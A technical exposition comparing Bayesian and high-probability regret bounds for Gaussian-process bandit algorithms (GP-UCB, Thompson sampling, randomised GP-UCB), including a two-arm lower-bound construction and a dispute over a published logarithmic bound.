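The per-round bound on the average uses the prior in two places. First, the excess lemma, like the confidence event, uses the posterior distribution of f(x) at every point. Second, the saving of a factor of two depends on the posterior mean being right on average at the chosen point, which generally fails for a fixed function. GP-UCB favours points where the posterior mean is high, and some of those means are high because the noise was favourable. The posterior mean accounts for this selection on average over functions from the prior, but it may not for a particular function, and then the expected value of μ_{t−1}(x_t) − f(x_t) can be positive.

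The crude conversion survives better than the refined one. For a fixed function the range W is just a number, so any high-probability bound B(T, δ) over the noise gives

E[R_T given f] ≤ B(T, δ) + δ T W.

In the RKHS class with k(x, x) ≤ 1, the range of f is at most twice its norm. Setting δ = 1/T therefore adds at most twice the norm limit to the bound on expected regret, which holds for every function in the class.

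## Thompson sampling: a bound on the average and what it says about single runs

GP-UCB needs a confidence parameter, and its guarantees depend on the value the user picks. Thompson sampling (GP-TS) has no such parameter because it explores through random draws from the posterior. Its bound on Bayesian cumulative regret (BCR) is at least as good as GP-UCB's, but the proof averages over objectives at a step where the GP-UCB proof doesn't need to, so it gives much weaker guarantees for single runs.

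### The algorithm

Round t of GP-TS has four steps:

1. Compute the posterior distribution of f from the t − 1 earlier trials.
2. Draw a random function g_t from that posterior.
3. Pick the point x_t where g_t is largest.
4. Observe y_t and add it to the data.

On a finite domain, step 2 is a single draw from a multivariate normal distribution with |X| coordinates. On a continuous domain, implementations cannot draw the whole function exactly, so they use approximations. Takeno and Iwazaki do not analyse the approximation error, so their theorems apply to an idealised version of the algorithm.

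After one reading of 1 at a, the points a and b from before have posterior means 0.8 and 0.64, variances 0.2 and 0.488, and covariance 0.16. The difference g(a) − g(b) then has mean 0.16 and variance 0.2 + 0.488 − 0.32 = 0.368, so it is positive with probability 0.60. GP-TS returns to a 60% of the time and tries b 40% of the time. These are also the posterior probabilities that a and b are the better point, which is why the method is also called probability matching. Given the same data, GP-UCB would pick the same point every time.

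Russo and Van Roy also point out that Thompson sampling can be easier to compute. If f is linear and the domain is a polytope, maximising a sampled function is an ordinary linear program, while maximising the usual upper confidence bound is NP-hard.

### The regret decomposition

Let D be the data from the first t − 1 rounds, and let U_t be any function of x that depends only on D. Given D, the objective f has the posterior distribution, and g_t is a fresh draw from that same distribution. Their maximisers x* and x_t must then have the same distribution too. Since U_t is a fixed function once D is known,

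E[U_t(x*) given D] = E[U_t(x_t) given D].

Adding and subtracting these equal quantities gives Russo and Van Roy's decomposition of the expected regret in round t:

E[f(x*) − f(x_t)] = E[f(x*) − U_t(x*)] + E[U_t(x_t) − f(x_t)].

For GP-UCB the corresponding relation is an inequality that holds only for the upper bound u_t that the algorithm maximises, whereas for GP-TS it is an equality that holds for any U_t. GP-TS never computes U_t, so the proof can use whichever U_t gives the smallest bound. The argument doesn't require a Gaussian process, and Russo and Van Roy also use it with other priors.

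### A bound on BCR

The simplest choice for U_t is the upper confidence bound μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}(x) with β_t = 2 log(|X|t²/√(2π)). The excess lemma from the GP-UCB analysis bounds the sum of the terms E[f(x*) − U_t(x*)] by π²/6. The other term averages to β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}(x_t), as it did for GP-UCB, because x_t is independent of f given the data. Summing over rounds gives the same bound on BCR as for GP-UCB, which is of order Õ(√(Tγ_T)). In the running example (100 points, 1,000 rounds, noise variance 0.25, γ_T = 10), the bound is 661. Russo and Van Roy use t² + 1 in place of t² and have 1 in place of π²/6. The series they bound by 1 sums to about 1.08, but the difference has no practical effect.

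In GP-TS, β_t appears only in the proof, so changing it does not change the algorithm. A constant β of 14.4 lowers the bound at 1,000 rounds to 453. GP-UCB run with β = 14.4 has the same bound at that horizon, but that value would be too small for much longer runs. The GP-TS proof can use a different β for each horizon.

Taking U_t to be the posterior mean itself does better still. The term E[μ_{t−1}(x_t) − f(x_t)] is then exactly zero, and the whole expected regret is E[f(x*) − μ_{t−1}(x*)]. Let Z be the largest value over x of (f(x) − μ_{t−1}(x))/σ_{t−1}(x), or zero if that is negative. Then f(x*) − μ_{t−1}(x*) ≤ Zσ_{t−1}(x*), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

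E[r_t] ≤ √(E[Z²]) · √(E[σ_{t−1}²(x*)]).

A union bound over the points gives E[Z²] ≤ 2 log(|X|/2) + 2. In the other factor x* can be swapped for x_t, because the two have the same distribution given the data, and the information gain limits the variances at the chosen points. The result is

BCR_T ≤ √(C T γ_T (2 log(|X|/2) + 2)),

where C = 2/log(1 + σ⁻²), as for GP-UCB. The bound has no log T factor and equals 349 in the running example. Takeno, Inatsu and colleagues, in *Posterior Sampling-Based Bayesian Optimization with Tighter Bayesian Regret Bounds*, were the first to show that Thompson sampling attains this tighter kind of bound, which a randomised variant of GP-UCB was already known to attain.

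On a continuous domain, the proof rounds both x* and x_t to a grid, and the rounded points still have the same distribution. The decomposition then contains the posterior standard deviation at the grid point nearest x_t, but the information gain controls the standard deviation at x_t itself. Takeno and Iwazaki handle this with a known limit on how fast σ_{t−1} can change. For a squared exponential kernel, it changes by at most √2/ℓ per unit of L1 distance. With a fine enough grid the correction is negligible, and the bound is of order √(Tγ_T log T).

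There is another route to a bound on the average. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014 paper) defines the information ratio of a round as the squared expected regret divided by the expected information that the trial gives about which point is best. If the ratio never exceeds λ, then

E[R_T] ≤ √(λ H T),

where H is the entropy of x* under the prior, because the trials cannot reveal more about x* than there was to learn. For linear objectives in d dimensions, with rewards confined to an interval of length 1, λ = d/2 works for Thompson sampling. With 100 equally likely maximisers, ten dimensions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 152. The ratio compares two averages under the posterior, so this route also gives no direct control of a single run.

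### Where the proof averages over f

The argument depends on the equality E[U_t(x*) | D] = E[U_t(x_t) | D], which requires f to be random, with the posterior as its distribution given the data. If f is fixed, x* is one particular point, and the posterior is no longer its distribution.

In the example with a and b, let U_t add three posterior standard deviations to the posterior mean, so that U_t(a) = 2.14 and U_t(b) = 2.74. Given the data, x* and x_t are independent, and each equals a with probability 0.60. With probability 0.24, the maximiser is b and the algorithm picks a, so U_t(x*) − U_t(x_t) is +0.59. With the same probability, the maximiser is a and the algorithm picks b, so the difference is −0.59. The average difference is therefore zero. But if f is a fixed function with its maximum at b, the negative case cannot occur, and the average difference is 0.60 × 0.59 ≈ 0.36.

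The same problem arises along a single run. The algorithm makes a fresh draw in every round, so the randomness in its draws tends to even out over many rounds, but the objective is drawn only once. If U_t(x*) is unusually high in one round because the data have been misleading about x*, it may well be high in the next round too. The differences U_t(x*) − U_t(x_t) therefore do not form a martingale difference sequence (a sequence in which each term has mean zero given everything before it, including the earlier terms), which standard concentration inequalities such as Azuma–Hoeffding require.

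The posterior variances show the same gap between the average and single runs. For GP-TS, the sum of the variances at x* satisfies the information-gain bound on average, but on a particular run it can be much larger if the algorithm has stopped sampling near x*, as can also happen with GP-UCB.

### From the average to single runs

Markov's inequality turns the bound on BCR into a joint high-probability bound (over f, the noise and the algorithm's draws) that is larger by a factor of 1/δ. In the running example, this gives 349/0.05, or about 7,000, at 95% confidence, which is hardly better than a bound that ignores the algorithm. With probability at least 95%, all 100 values of f lie within 3.9 of zero, so the regret of any 1,000 choices is at most 7,800. At δ = 0.0005, the Markov bound is 699,000, while the bound that ignores the algorithm is 9,900. The Markov bound grows like √(Tγ_T) and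 the other like T, so the Markov bound is smaller once T is large enough, but a smaller δ requires a larger T.

The inequality applies to one horizon at a time. Since R_T never decreases as T grows, we can get a bound for all T at once by applying the inequality at T = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and dividing δ among those horizons. This bound is larger by a factor of order (log T)².

Takeno and Iwazaki improve the dependence on δ by bounding the average of R_T² instead of R_T. For a finite domain they prove

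E[R_T²] ≤ 12 C T (β_T + 1) γ_T + β_T^(1/2), with β_T = 2 log(24|X|T²/√(2π)),

which is of order Tγ_T log T. Markov's inequality applied to R_T² then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T = O(√(Tγ_T log T / δ)).

The decomposition used for the average is no help with the square. The difference U_t(x*) − U_t(x_t) averages to zero, but its square does not. Their proof brings in the sampled function g_t instead. Because x_t maximises g_t,

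r_t ≤ [f(x*) − g_t(x*)] + [g_t(x_t) − f(x_t)].

Inserting the posterior mean and the upper confidence bound U_t splits each bracket into three terms. The bracket at x* becomes the sum of the excess f(x*) − U_t(x*), the width β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}(x*) and the sampling error μ_{t−1}(x*) − g_t(x*). The bracket at x_t splits in the same way, with f and g_t exchanged. This gives 6T terms over T rounds. After any negative excess is replaced by zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds R_T² by 6T times the sum of the squared terms.

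The squares are easy to average. The squared excesses contribute at most β_T^(1/2) in total, by a version of the excess lemma for squares. Given the data, g_t is independent of x*, so the squared sampling error at x* averages to σ_{t−1}²(x*). Likewise, f is independent of x_t given the data, so the squared error of the posterior mean at x_t averages to σ_{t−1}²(x_t). These two variances have the same average, and the sum of σ_{t−1}²(x_t) over rounds is at most Cγ_T.

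The second-moment bound also limits how often GP-TS can have regret proportional to T. The bound on the average allows this with probability of order √(γ_T/T), and the second-moment bound reduces that probability to order γ_T log T/T. Higher moments do not help, at least with this argument. Repeating it with fourth powers gives a bound of order (T³γ_T/δ)^(1/4), up to logarithms. This is smaller than the second-moment bound only when δ is below γ_T/T, and for such δ both bounds exceed T and are useless.

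The table shows what extra confidence costs in the running example.

| Bound on R_T | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.0005 | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB, with β_t set for each δ | 1,476 | 1,624 | about 10% |
| GP-TS, from the average | about 7,000 | about 699,000 | 100-fold |
| GP-TS, from the second moment | about 11,200 | about 112,000 | 10-fold |
| Any algorithm, from the range of f | about 7,800 | about 9,900 | about 27% |

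For GP-TS, the second-moment bound is the larger of the two at δ = 0.05 because its constants are worse, and it becomes the smaller only when δ drops below about 0.02. Neither bound is useful at δ = 0.0005 and 1,000 rounds. GP-UCB's bounds are much smaller, but they belong to two different algorithms, one for each δ, whereas the GP-TS bounds apply to the same algorithm at every δ.

Better proofs can improve these figures only so far, because a two-arm problem rules out a bound that grows like log(1/δ) for GP-TS. Changing the algorithm may avoid this limit. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) obtains logarithmic dependence on 1/δ for a modified version of Thompson sampling whose draws favour functions with high maxima. The proof bounds exponential moments instead of the averages used for expected regret. Takeno and Iwazaki conjecture that inflating the posterior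 variance would have a similar effect for GP-TS.

### Is a bound on the average simply weaker?

Kristiadi's lecture notes, *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), call high-probability regret bounds stronger than bounds on expected regret. One reason, given in the discussion of GP-TS, is that an average-case analysis may fail to account for outliers.

Yet a high-probability bound can fail to reflect rare runs with very large regret that raise the average. If one run in a thousand has a regret of a million, such runs add 1,000 to the BCR but need not change a 95% bound, as with the strategy that always plays arm 1.

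The remark is right in one case, when a single algorithm satisfies R_T ≤ A + B√(log(1/δ)) for every δ between 0 and 1. Integrating over δ then gives E[R_T] ≤ A + 0.89B, so the high-probability bound implies the bound on the average with almost no loss. The GP-UCB theorem in the lecture notes does not meet this condition because its algorithm depends on δ.

For a user who will optimise one function once, a 95% bound of 1,476 on the regret is more useful than a bound of 349 on the average regret, which by itself guarantees only 7,000 at that confidence. For someone who runs thousands of optimisations and cares about the total regret, the average is what matters.

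Sometimes an algorithm can achieve low average regret only if some runs have high regret. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026 paper) studies K independent arms, A of which are optimal, and considers expected regret for a fixed problem, with no prior. The best achievable worst-case rate is of order √T·(K − A)/K, up to logarithms. Any algorithm that comes close to this rate must, on some problem, have regret of order √T (again up to logarithms) with probability at least of order (K − A)/K. With 99 optimal arms out of 100, the expected regret is of order √T/100, and on the order of 1% of runs account for essentially all of it. Such an algorithm cannot have a high-probability bound at the smaller rate once δ is well below that share.

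### Russo and Van Roy's simulation

Russo and Van Roy compared Thompson sampling with upper-confidence-bound algorithms on a linear problem, which is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. The objective had ten unknown coefficients, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. There were 100 actions, each described by ten features drawn uniformly between −1/√10 and 1/√10, and the noise had standard deviation 1. They averaged results over 5,000 trials of 1,000 rounds each. The competitors included GP-UCB and a linear algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with confidence sets designed for a fixed coefficient vector.

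| Algorithm | Settings | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear UCB | δ = 1, regularisation tuned, true length of the coefficient vector supplied | 339.7 |
| GP-UCB | δ = 1 | 198.7 |
| Thompson sampling | none | 97.5 |
| GP-UCB with constant β | β tuned to minimise average regret over the 1,000 rounds | 68.9 |

Picking actions at random would lose over 4,000 on average, so all four algorithms learn quickly. Russo and Van Roy attribute the poor results of the two theoretically derived UCB rules to confidence sets that are too wide. Even at δ = 1, GP-UCB adds about 6.2 posterior standard deviations to the posterior mean in the last round. The tuned version beats Thompson sampling, but it was tuned on the same quantity the table uses to rank the algorithms, and it requires a known horizon.

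These averages estimate BCR under the prior that generated the coefficients, not a 95% bound or the regret on any particular function. The bound on the average can apply even when the high-probability bound guarantees nothing. At δ = 1, the theorem by Srinivas and colleagues holds with probability at least 0, but the expected excess over all rounds is still at most 0.4 times the largest prior standard deviation.

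The bound is loose here too. The prior variance of an action's value is at most 10 and γ_T is at most about 35, so the bound from inserting the posterior mean is about 1,680 for Thompson sampling, roughly 17 times the simulated average.

Russo and Van Roy report no quantiles or standard deviations, and rare failures would barely change the averages. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing completely, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such failure in 5,000 trials. A single failure with a regret of 4,000 would raise the average by only 0.8.

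## A two-arm problem where Thompson sampling fails with small probability

Takeno and Iwazaki devised a two-arm problem that rules out a log(1/δ) bound for GP-TS. In this problem, the probability that GP-TS plays the worse arm in half of its T rounds shrinks no faster than a power of 1/T.

### How the algorithm gets stuck

Under the prior, each arm's value has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two values have correlation 1/2. The noise has variance 1. For every horizon T > e,

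P(R_T ≥ T/2) ≥ c_1/T^17,

where c_1 is a positive constant and the probability covers f, the noise and the algorithm's draws.

Suppose both arms happen to have values far above anything the prior would suggest, say f(1) = 10.5 and f(2) = 11.5. GP-TS has no data in round 1, so it picks each arm with probability 1/2. If it picks arm 1 and keeps picking it, then after t trials with average reading ȳ the posterior means are tȳ/(t+1) for arm 1 and tȳ/(2(t+1)) for arm 2. The difference f(2) − f(1) is normal with

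mean −tȳ/(2(t+1)) and variance (3t/4 + 1)/(t+1).

The model credits arm 2 with half of whatever it learns about arm 1. A high reading therefore raises both estimates, but it raises arm 1's twice as much, and the untried arm falls behind by about ȳ/2. GP-TS picks arm 1 again with probability

Φ( tȳ / (2√(t+1) √(3t/4+1)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. After one reading of 10.5, it picks arm 2 with probability 0.25%. After ten such readings the probability is about 3 in 100 million. The model remains quite uncertain about arm 2, since the variance of the difference never falls below 3/4, but the true value of 11.5 lies more than seven posterior standard deviations above the estimate of about 5.25.

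On this function, GP-TS in effect picks an arm at random in round 1 and keeps playing it. About half of its runs play arm 1 and incur a regret of 1 per round, and the other half play arm 2 and incur almost no regret.

The failure would also occur with independent arms, because the estimate for arm 2 would stay at 0 and the untried arm would look even worse. A high reading on arm 1 would raise both estimates equally only if the correlation were 1. In this example, a correlation of 1/2 is too weak to prevent the failure.

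### The probability of the three events

The proof finds a lower bound on the probability that three events happen together:

- f(1) ≥ 4√(log T) and f(2) ≥ f(1) + 1.
- The running average of the noise never drops below −1 in the first T/2 rounds.
- GP-TS picks arm 1 in every one of those rounds.

When all three happen, GP-TS loses at least 1 in each of T/2 rounds.

The values can be written as f(1) = Z_0 + Z_1 and f(2) = Z_0 + Z_2, where Z_0, Z_1 and Z_2 are independent normal variables with variance 1/2. This reproduces the prior. It is enough that Z_0 ≥ 4√(log T), Z_1 ≥ 0 and Z_2 ≥ Z_1 + 1. The conditions on Z_1 and Z_2 hold together with a fixed positive probability. The threshold for Z_0 is 4√(2 log T) standard deviations, so Z_0 exceeds it with probability of order T^(−16)/√(log T). Takeno and Iwazaki absorb the √(log T) factor by rounding the exponent up to 17.

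The noise event is common. For normal noise with variance 1, its probability is about 0.80 even over an unlimited horizon.

The first two events together keep ȳ positive, so GP-TS picks arm 1 with probability at least 1/2 in each of the first ten rounds. After that, ȳ is high enough that this probability is at least 1 − 1/T per round. Given these two events, GP-TS therefore picks arm 1 in all of the first T/2 rounds with probability at least 2^(−10) · (1 − 1/T)^(T/2), which is at least 2^(−11).

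Only the event on the arms' values becomes rarer as T grows, so the theorem's failures come from very unusual functions on which GP-TS fails often. At T = 1,000, both values must lie more than 10.5 prior standard deviations above the mean, which has probability about 10^(−38).

### What the theorem rules out

Suppose GP-TS satisfied R_T ≤ A √(Tγ_T) log(T/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, for some fixed A and every T and δ. With two arms, γ_T is about log T. If δ = c_1/(2T^17), then log(T/δ) is about 18 log T, and the bound is of order √T (log T)^(3/2), which is below T/2 for large T. The regret could then reach T/2 with probability at most c_1/(2T^17). By the theorem, this probability is at least c_1/T^17, which is a contradiction.

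The same argument excludes small powers of 1/δ. If regret of T/2 has probability at least of order T^(−p), then a bound of order √T · (1/δ)^κ, up to logarithms, can hold for every δ only if κ is at least 1/(2p). With p = 17 this gives κ ≥ 1/34. The second-moment bound has κ = 1/2, so the two results leave open whether a bound holds with κ between 1/34 and 1/2.

The contradiction arises only when δ shrinks as a power of 1/T. For a fixed level such as δ = 0.05, the theorem doesn't exclude a much better bound.

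The effect on BCR is negligible. At 1,000 rounds, an event of probability 10^(−38) with regret of about 1,000 adds about 10^(−35) to the average. The second-moment bound also limits the contribution of all runs with linear regret. On such runs R_T ≤ 2R_T²/T, so they add at most 2E[R_T²]/T to BCR. For two arms this is of order (log T)², while the bound on BCR is of order √(T log T). A bound on the average can therefore hold even when failures rule out any logarithmic bound on single runs.

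### How seriously to take the exponent 17

Takeno and Iwazaki state the theorem with an unspecified positive exponent, and the value 17 appears only in the proof. They caution that the theorem does not show that their 1/√δ bound is tight, and that it is unclear whether a similar lower bound holds on a continuous domain.

The exponent is larger than necessary. For GP-TS to pick arm 2 with probability about 1/T per round, ȳ only has to be about √(6 log T), not 4√(log T). Ignoring smaller factors, two standard normal values with correlation 1/2 both exceed a level c with probability e^(−c²/1.5), which is T^(−4) at c = √(6 log T). The same three events with a lower threshold therefore give any exponent above 4, which raises the smallest possible κ from 1/34 to 1/8. With independent arms, the calculation gives any exponent above 2.

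These improved exponents still cover only one kind of failure, in which both arms are extraordinarily good. GP-TS can also fail on ordinary functions if early noise misleads it, and evidence from bandits with fixed arms suggests this happens much more often.

### A published bound that conflicts with the theorem

Before Takeno and Iwazaki's theorem, Bayrooti, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, had stated a logarithmic bound. They study reinforcement learning, where the algorithm takes a sequence of actions in each episode and each action affects the situation in which it takes the next. With one action per episode the problem reduces to GP optimisation, and for that case they state that, with probability 1 − δ,

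R_T = O( log(T/δ) √(Tγ_T) ).

Their probability covers both the draw of the environment from the GP and the Thompson samples, so it is the same kind of joint probability as in the two-arm theorem. The two results cannot both hold. A constant hidden in the O(·) cannot reconcile them either, because the only δ-dependent constant in the proof approaches 7 as δ goes to zero.

The proof adapts an argument that Chowdhury and Gopalan devised in 2017 for a fixed function. In the notation of GP optimisation, let w_t(x) be the confidence width at x. Call a point saturated if its value falls short of the maximum by more than 2w_t(x), and let b_t be the unsaturated point with the smallest width. Bayrooti and colleagues argue that GP-TS picks an unsaturated point with probability at least 1/2 − δ, and conclude that

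E[w_t(x_t)] ≥ (1/2 − δ) w_t(b_t).

They then bound the regret in the round by 3w_t(b_t) + w_t(x_t), replace w_t(b_t) with a multiple of w_t(x_t), and bound the sum of the widths using γ_T, as in the GP-UCB proof.

Takeno and Iwazaki object to the displayed inequality. The set of saturated points and b_t both depend on f, so when f is random, the right-hand side is random too, and nothing guarantees that its realised value is below an average. They conjecture only that the transfer from fixed to random functions "may not be fully justified".

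The paper's own two-arm example shows the failure. Once GP-TS has tried arm 1 often enough, its width is less than half the gap, so arm 1 is saturated and b_t is arm 2. The width at arm 2 stays near 0.87 β_t^(1/2) because GP-TS never tries it, while the width at arm 1 shrinks like (β_t/(t+1))^(1/2). After 500 rounds, the width at b_t is about 19 times the width at the chosen point, and the ratio keeps growing.

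The probability 1/2 is also doubtful. Bayrooti and colleagues derive it from symmetry, arguing that the sampled function g_t exceeds f at x* half of the time. This would hold at a point chosen without regard to f, since f and g_t have the same posterior distribution, but x* is the point where f is highest. In round 1 with n independent arms, g_1(x*) must exceed the largest of n values drawn from its own distribution, which happens with probability 1/(n+1). For the two correlated arms the probability is 0.39, and on the stuck run it is below 10^(−12).

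Chowdhury and Gopalan avoid this difficulty by inflating the standard deviation of the draws from σ_{t−1} to β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}. Whenever the confidence interval at x* contains f(x*), that value is then at most one inflated standard deviation above the posterior mean, so the draw exceeds it with probability at least about 0.16. The same change makes failure much rarer in the two-arm example, because it would now require both arms to have values of order log T, which is less likely than any power of 1/T. This reasoning is behind Takeno and Iwazaki's conjecture that an inflated GP-TS has a logarithmic bound.

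The two-arm proof is short and uses only elementary properties of the normal distribution, so the logarithmic bound cannot hold for GP-TS without such a modification. For the same reason, Takeno and Iwazaki dispute a step in an earlier workshop paper by the same four authors, *Reinforcement Learning with Thompson Sampling*. Bayrooti and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and their paper's entry in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings showed no correction in August 2026. The dispute does not affect bounds on expected regret. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) prove a Bayesian regret bound for a similar algorithm in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, and every posterior-sampling result in their table of the best known bounds also bounds Bayesian regret.

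### Failures on every function: bandits with fixed arms

In the classical bandit problem, the arms have fixed, unknown means, and only the noise and the algorithm's choices are random. A good algorithm has expected regret of order log T for each fixed set of means. Lai and Robbins (1985) proved that when rewards are normal with variance 1, an algorithm that does well on every problem must, on average, play an arm whose mean is Δ below the best at least about 2 log T/Δ² times. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm optimized if it attains this bound on every problem, as Thompson sampling does.

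They show that optimized algorithms necessarily have a heavy tail. For normal rewards, and for any fixed set of distinct means, the number of times N that the algorithm plays the second-best arm satisfies

log P(N > x) / log x → −1

uniformly over x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, for any γ between 0 and 1. The probability of regret above x is therefore roughly 1/x, and regret proportional to T has probability roughly 1/T. Markov's inequality shows that the tail cannot be much heavier than this, because expected regret of order log T limits the probability of linear regret to order log T/T. Optimized algorithms come close to the worst tail that their average allows.

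The proof compares two problems. Let arm 1 have mean μ_1 and arm 2 a lower mean μ_2, and imagine a second problem in which arm 1 has a mean z below μ_2. In the second problem arm 1 is the worse arm, so an optimized algorithm plays it only about n = 2 log T/(μ_2 − z)² times and spends the remaining rounds on arm 2. The algorithm cannot tell which problem it faces except through the readings. If the first n readings of arm 1 in the real problem happen to look like draws with mean z, it behaves as it would in the second problem and abandons the better arm. Such readings have probability of about

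e^(−n(μ_1 − z)²/2) = T^(−((μ_1 − z)/(μ_2 − z))²).

With μ_1 = 1 and μ_2 = 0, the exponent is −4 for z = −1 and about −1.23 for z = −9, and it approaches −1 as z falls further. Failure is therefore most likely to come from a few extremely poor early readings of the best arm.

The opposite mistake, overrating arm 2, would require unusually high readings throughout the roughly T rounds the algorithm plays it, and the probability of this falls exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn confirm that the observed averages of the worse arms are close to their true means on runs with large regret.

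The exponent depends on the reward distribution. For Bernoulli rewards with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, it is log 0.4/log 0.5, or about 1.32, so the tail is somewhat lighter but still follows a power law.

In the two-arm theorem, Takeno and Iwazaki find functions of tiny prior probability on which GP-TS fails about half of the time, whereas Fan and Glynn find a failure probability of about 1/T on every fixed function. GP-TS with the correlated prior is plausibly also optimized for each fixed pair of values, because the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. If so, averaging over the prior gives linear regret with probability at least T^(−(1+ε)) for any ε > 0 and large T. The smallest possible κ would then be 1/2, and the 1/√δ bound would have the right power of δ.

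Similarly, Fan and Glynn show that for an optimized algorithm E[R_T²] grows roughly at least as fast as T, even though E[R_T] grows only like log T. The second-moment bound for GP-TS with two arms is of order T(log T)², which matches this growth up to logarithmic factors.

### Trading average regret for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn show that increasing the exploration of a UCB algorithm by a factor of 1 + b makes the tail of its regret lighter, from 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b). Expected regret on each fixed problem still grows like log T, but with a larger constant factor.

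An optimized UCB rule for normal rewards corresponds to β_t = 2 log t, while the schedule of Srinivas and colleagues grows twice as fast, like 4 log t. On a fixed problem with independent arms, the regret of GP-UCB at one setting of δ should therefore have a tail of about 1/x², which is also a power law. This is consistent with GP-UCB's logarithmic bound, because β_t changes with δ. A user who wants more safety can choose a smaller δ in advance, which unmodified GP-TS does not allow. Takeno and Iwazaki conjecture that other algorithms without some means of increasing exploration will fail in the same way, and they modelled their proof on one for GP-UCB with a constant β.

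Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, ask whether one algorithm can have both low expected regret and an exponentially small probability of linear regret. They fix the arm means between 0 and 1 and take the worst case over them. An algorithm is consistent if its expected regret on every fixed problem grows more slowly than any power of T. They prove that no consistent algorithm can have a probability of linear regret that falls like e^(−T^a) for any a > 0. If expected regret is of order log T on every problem, the worst-case probability of linear regret is at least a power of 1/T. They note that this covers Thompson sampling with normal priors.

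Giving up consistency makes a light tail possible. Their algorithm for two arms, a version of successive elimination, plays both arms in turn until their confidence intervals separate and then drops the worse one. The usual interval after n plays of an arm has half-width σ√(η log T/n), where η is a tuning constant. They use

σ√(ηT log T)/n

instead, which is wider by a factor of √(T/n). The worst-case expected regret remains of order √(T log T), while the probability of regret above cT falls like e^(−C√T) for some constant C that depends on c. They also prove that no algorithm with worst-case expected regret near √T can achieve a faster rate.

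| Result | Objective | Algorithm | Probability of regret proportional to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeno and Iwazaki, lower bound | drawn from the prior | GP-TS, two arms | at least c_1/T^17 |
| Takeno and Iwazaki, second moment | drawn from the prior | GP-TS, two arms | at most order (log T)²/T |
| Fan and Glynn | fixed, any set of distinct means | optimized, normal rewards | about 1/T |
| Simchi-Levi and colleagues, lower bound | fixed, worst case | any with regret of order log T on each problem | at least a power of 1/T |
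| Simchi-Levi and colleagues, new algorithm | fixed, worst case | elimination with wider intervals | at most e^(−C√T) |

For K arms, a refinement of the new interval gives a single algorithm whose regret is at most of order

√(KT) · log(T/δ)/√(log T)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ at once. The user never has to supply δ. This is the kind of guarantee that the two-arm theorem rules out for GP-TS, and here it holds for fixed arms, with no prior.

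The wider intervals increase regret on easy problems. With two arms whose means differ by 1, 10,000 rounds, σ = 1 and η = 4, the usual intervals separate after about 147 plays of each arm, so the regret is about 147. The wider intervals need about 1,214 plays, and the regret is about eight times as large. The gap widens with the horizon, since regret grows like log T with the usual intervals and like √(T log T) with the wider ones.

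The follow-up *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) works out the best possible trade-off for algorithms between these two extremes. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also extend their design to linear objectives, which correspond to a GP with a linear kernel, except that the coefficients are fixed rather than drawn from a prior.

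## Randomised GP-UCB: averaging over the algorithm's own random choices

The confidence parameter of GP-UCB grows with log t, and in simulations its theoretical values make the algorithm explore too much. On a finite domain, randomised GP-UCB avoids this growth by drawing the parameter at random in every round. Takeno and colleagues proved a bound on its Bayesian cumulative regret (BCR), which is averaged over the algorithm's draws as well as over the objective and the noise, but they also question whether that average is a fair measure.

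### A constant parameter gives linear regret

Takeno and colleagues show that if β is kept constant instead of growing, BCR can grow in proportion to T, however large the constant. Their example has two arms with prior mean 0, covariance ρ below 1 and noise variance 1. Arm 1 has prior variance 1 and arm 2 has 0.99, a difference that only ensures that GP-UCB starts with arm 1.

Write c for β^(1/2). After t plays of arm 1 with average reading ȳ, the posterior means are tȳ/(t+1) for arm 1 and ρtȳ/(t+1) for arm 2. Arm 1 therefore leads by

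(1 − ρ) · tȳ/(t+1).

The uncertainty term can favour arm 2 by at most c, because the posterior standard deviation there is at most 1. GP-UCB stays with arm 1 as long as the lead is at least c. This happens in every round if

- f(1) ≥ 2 max(1, c)/(1 − ρ) + 1,
- f(2) > f(1) + 1, and
- the running average of the noise never drops below −1.

The first and third conditions keep ȳ at or above 2 max(1, c)/(1 − ρ), and t/(t+1) is at least 1/2, so the lead never falls below c. GP-UCB then incurs regret of more than 1 in every round. The three conditions hold together with a positive probability that does not depend on T, so BCR is at least that probability times T. GP-TS can fail in a similar way, but this requires larger arm values as T grows, so the failure becomes less likely and barely affects the average.

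The linear term can be very small. If the arms are independent, f(1) ≥ c + 1 is enough in the first condition. With β = 1, failures of this kind then add at least about 0.00007 to the average regret per round, but with β = 9 the figure is about 10^(−10). Misleading noise is a more likely cause of failure at β = 9. If the arms have values 0.5 and 1.5, a first reading of arm 2 below −3.24 pushes its upper bound under 0.5, and GP-UCB then normally never returns to it. Such a reading has a probability of about one in a million.

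None of this would be visible in 1,000 rounds, so it is consistent with Russo and Van Roy's simulation, in which a tuned constant β had the lowest average regret. A user who knows the horizon can choose a constant to suit it, but no single constant works at every horizon.

### Drawing the parameter afresh each round

Berk and colleagues proposed drawing the confidence parameter from a Gamma distribution in 2020. Takeno and colleagues found gaps in the regret analysis and repaired it, but the mean of the Gamma distribution still had to grow with t. In 2023 Takeno and colleagues therefore proposed a different distribution. In round t the new algorithm draws

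ζ_t = 2 log(|X|/2) + Z_t,

where Z_t is exponential with mean 2 and independent of everything before it. It then picks the point that maximises

v_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) + ζ_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x).

For 100 points, every draw of the confidence parameter is at least 7.8, and the mean is 9.8. GP-UCB with the schedule from the expected-regret bound uses a value of 35.0 in round 1,000.

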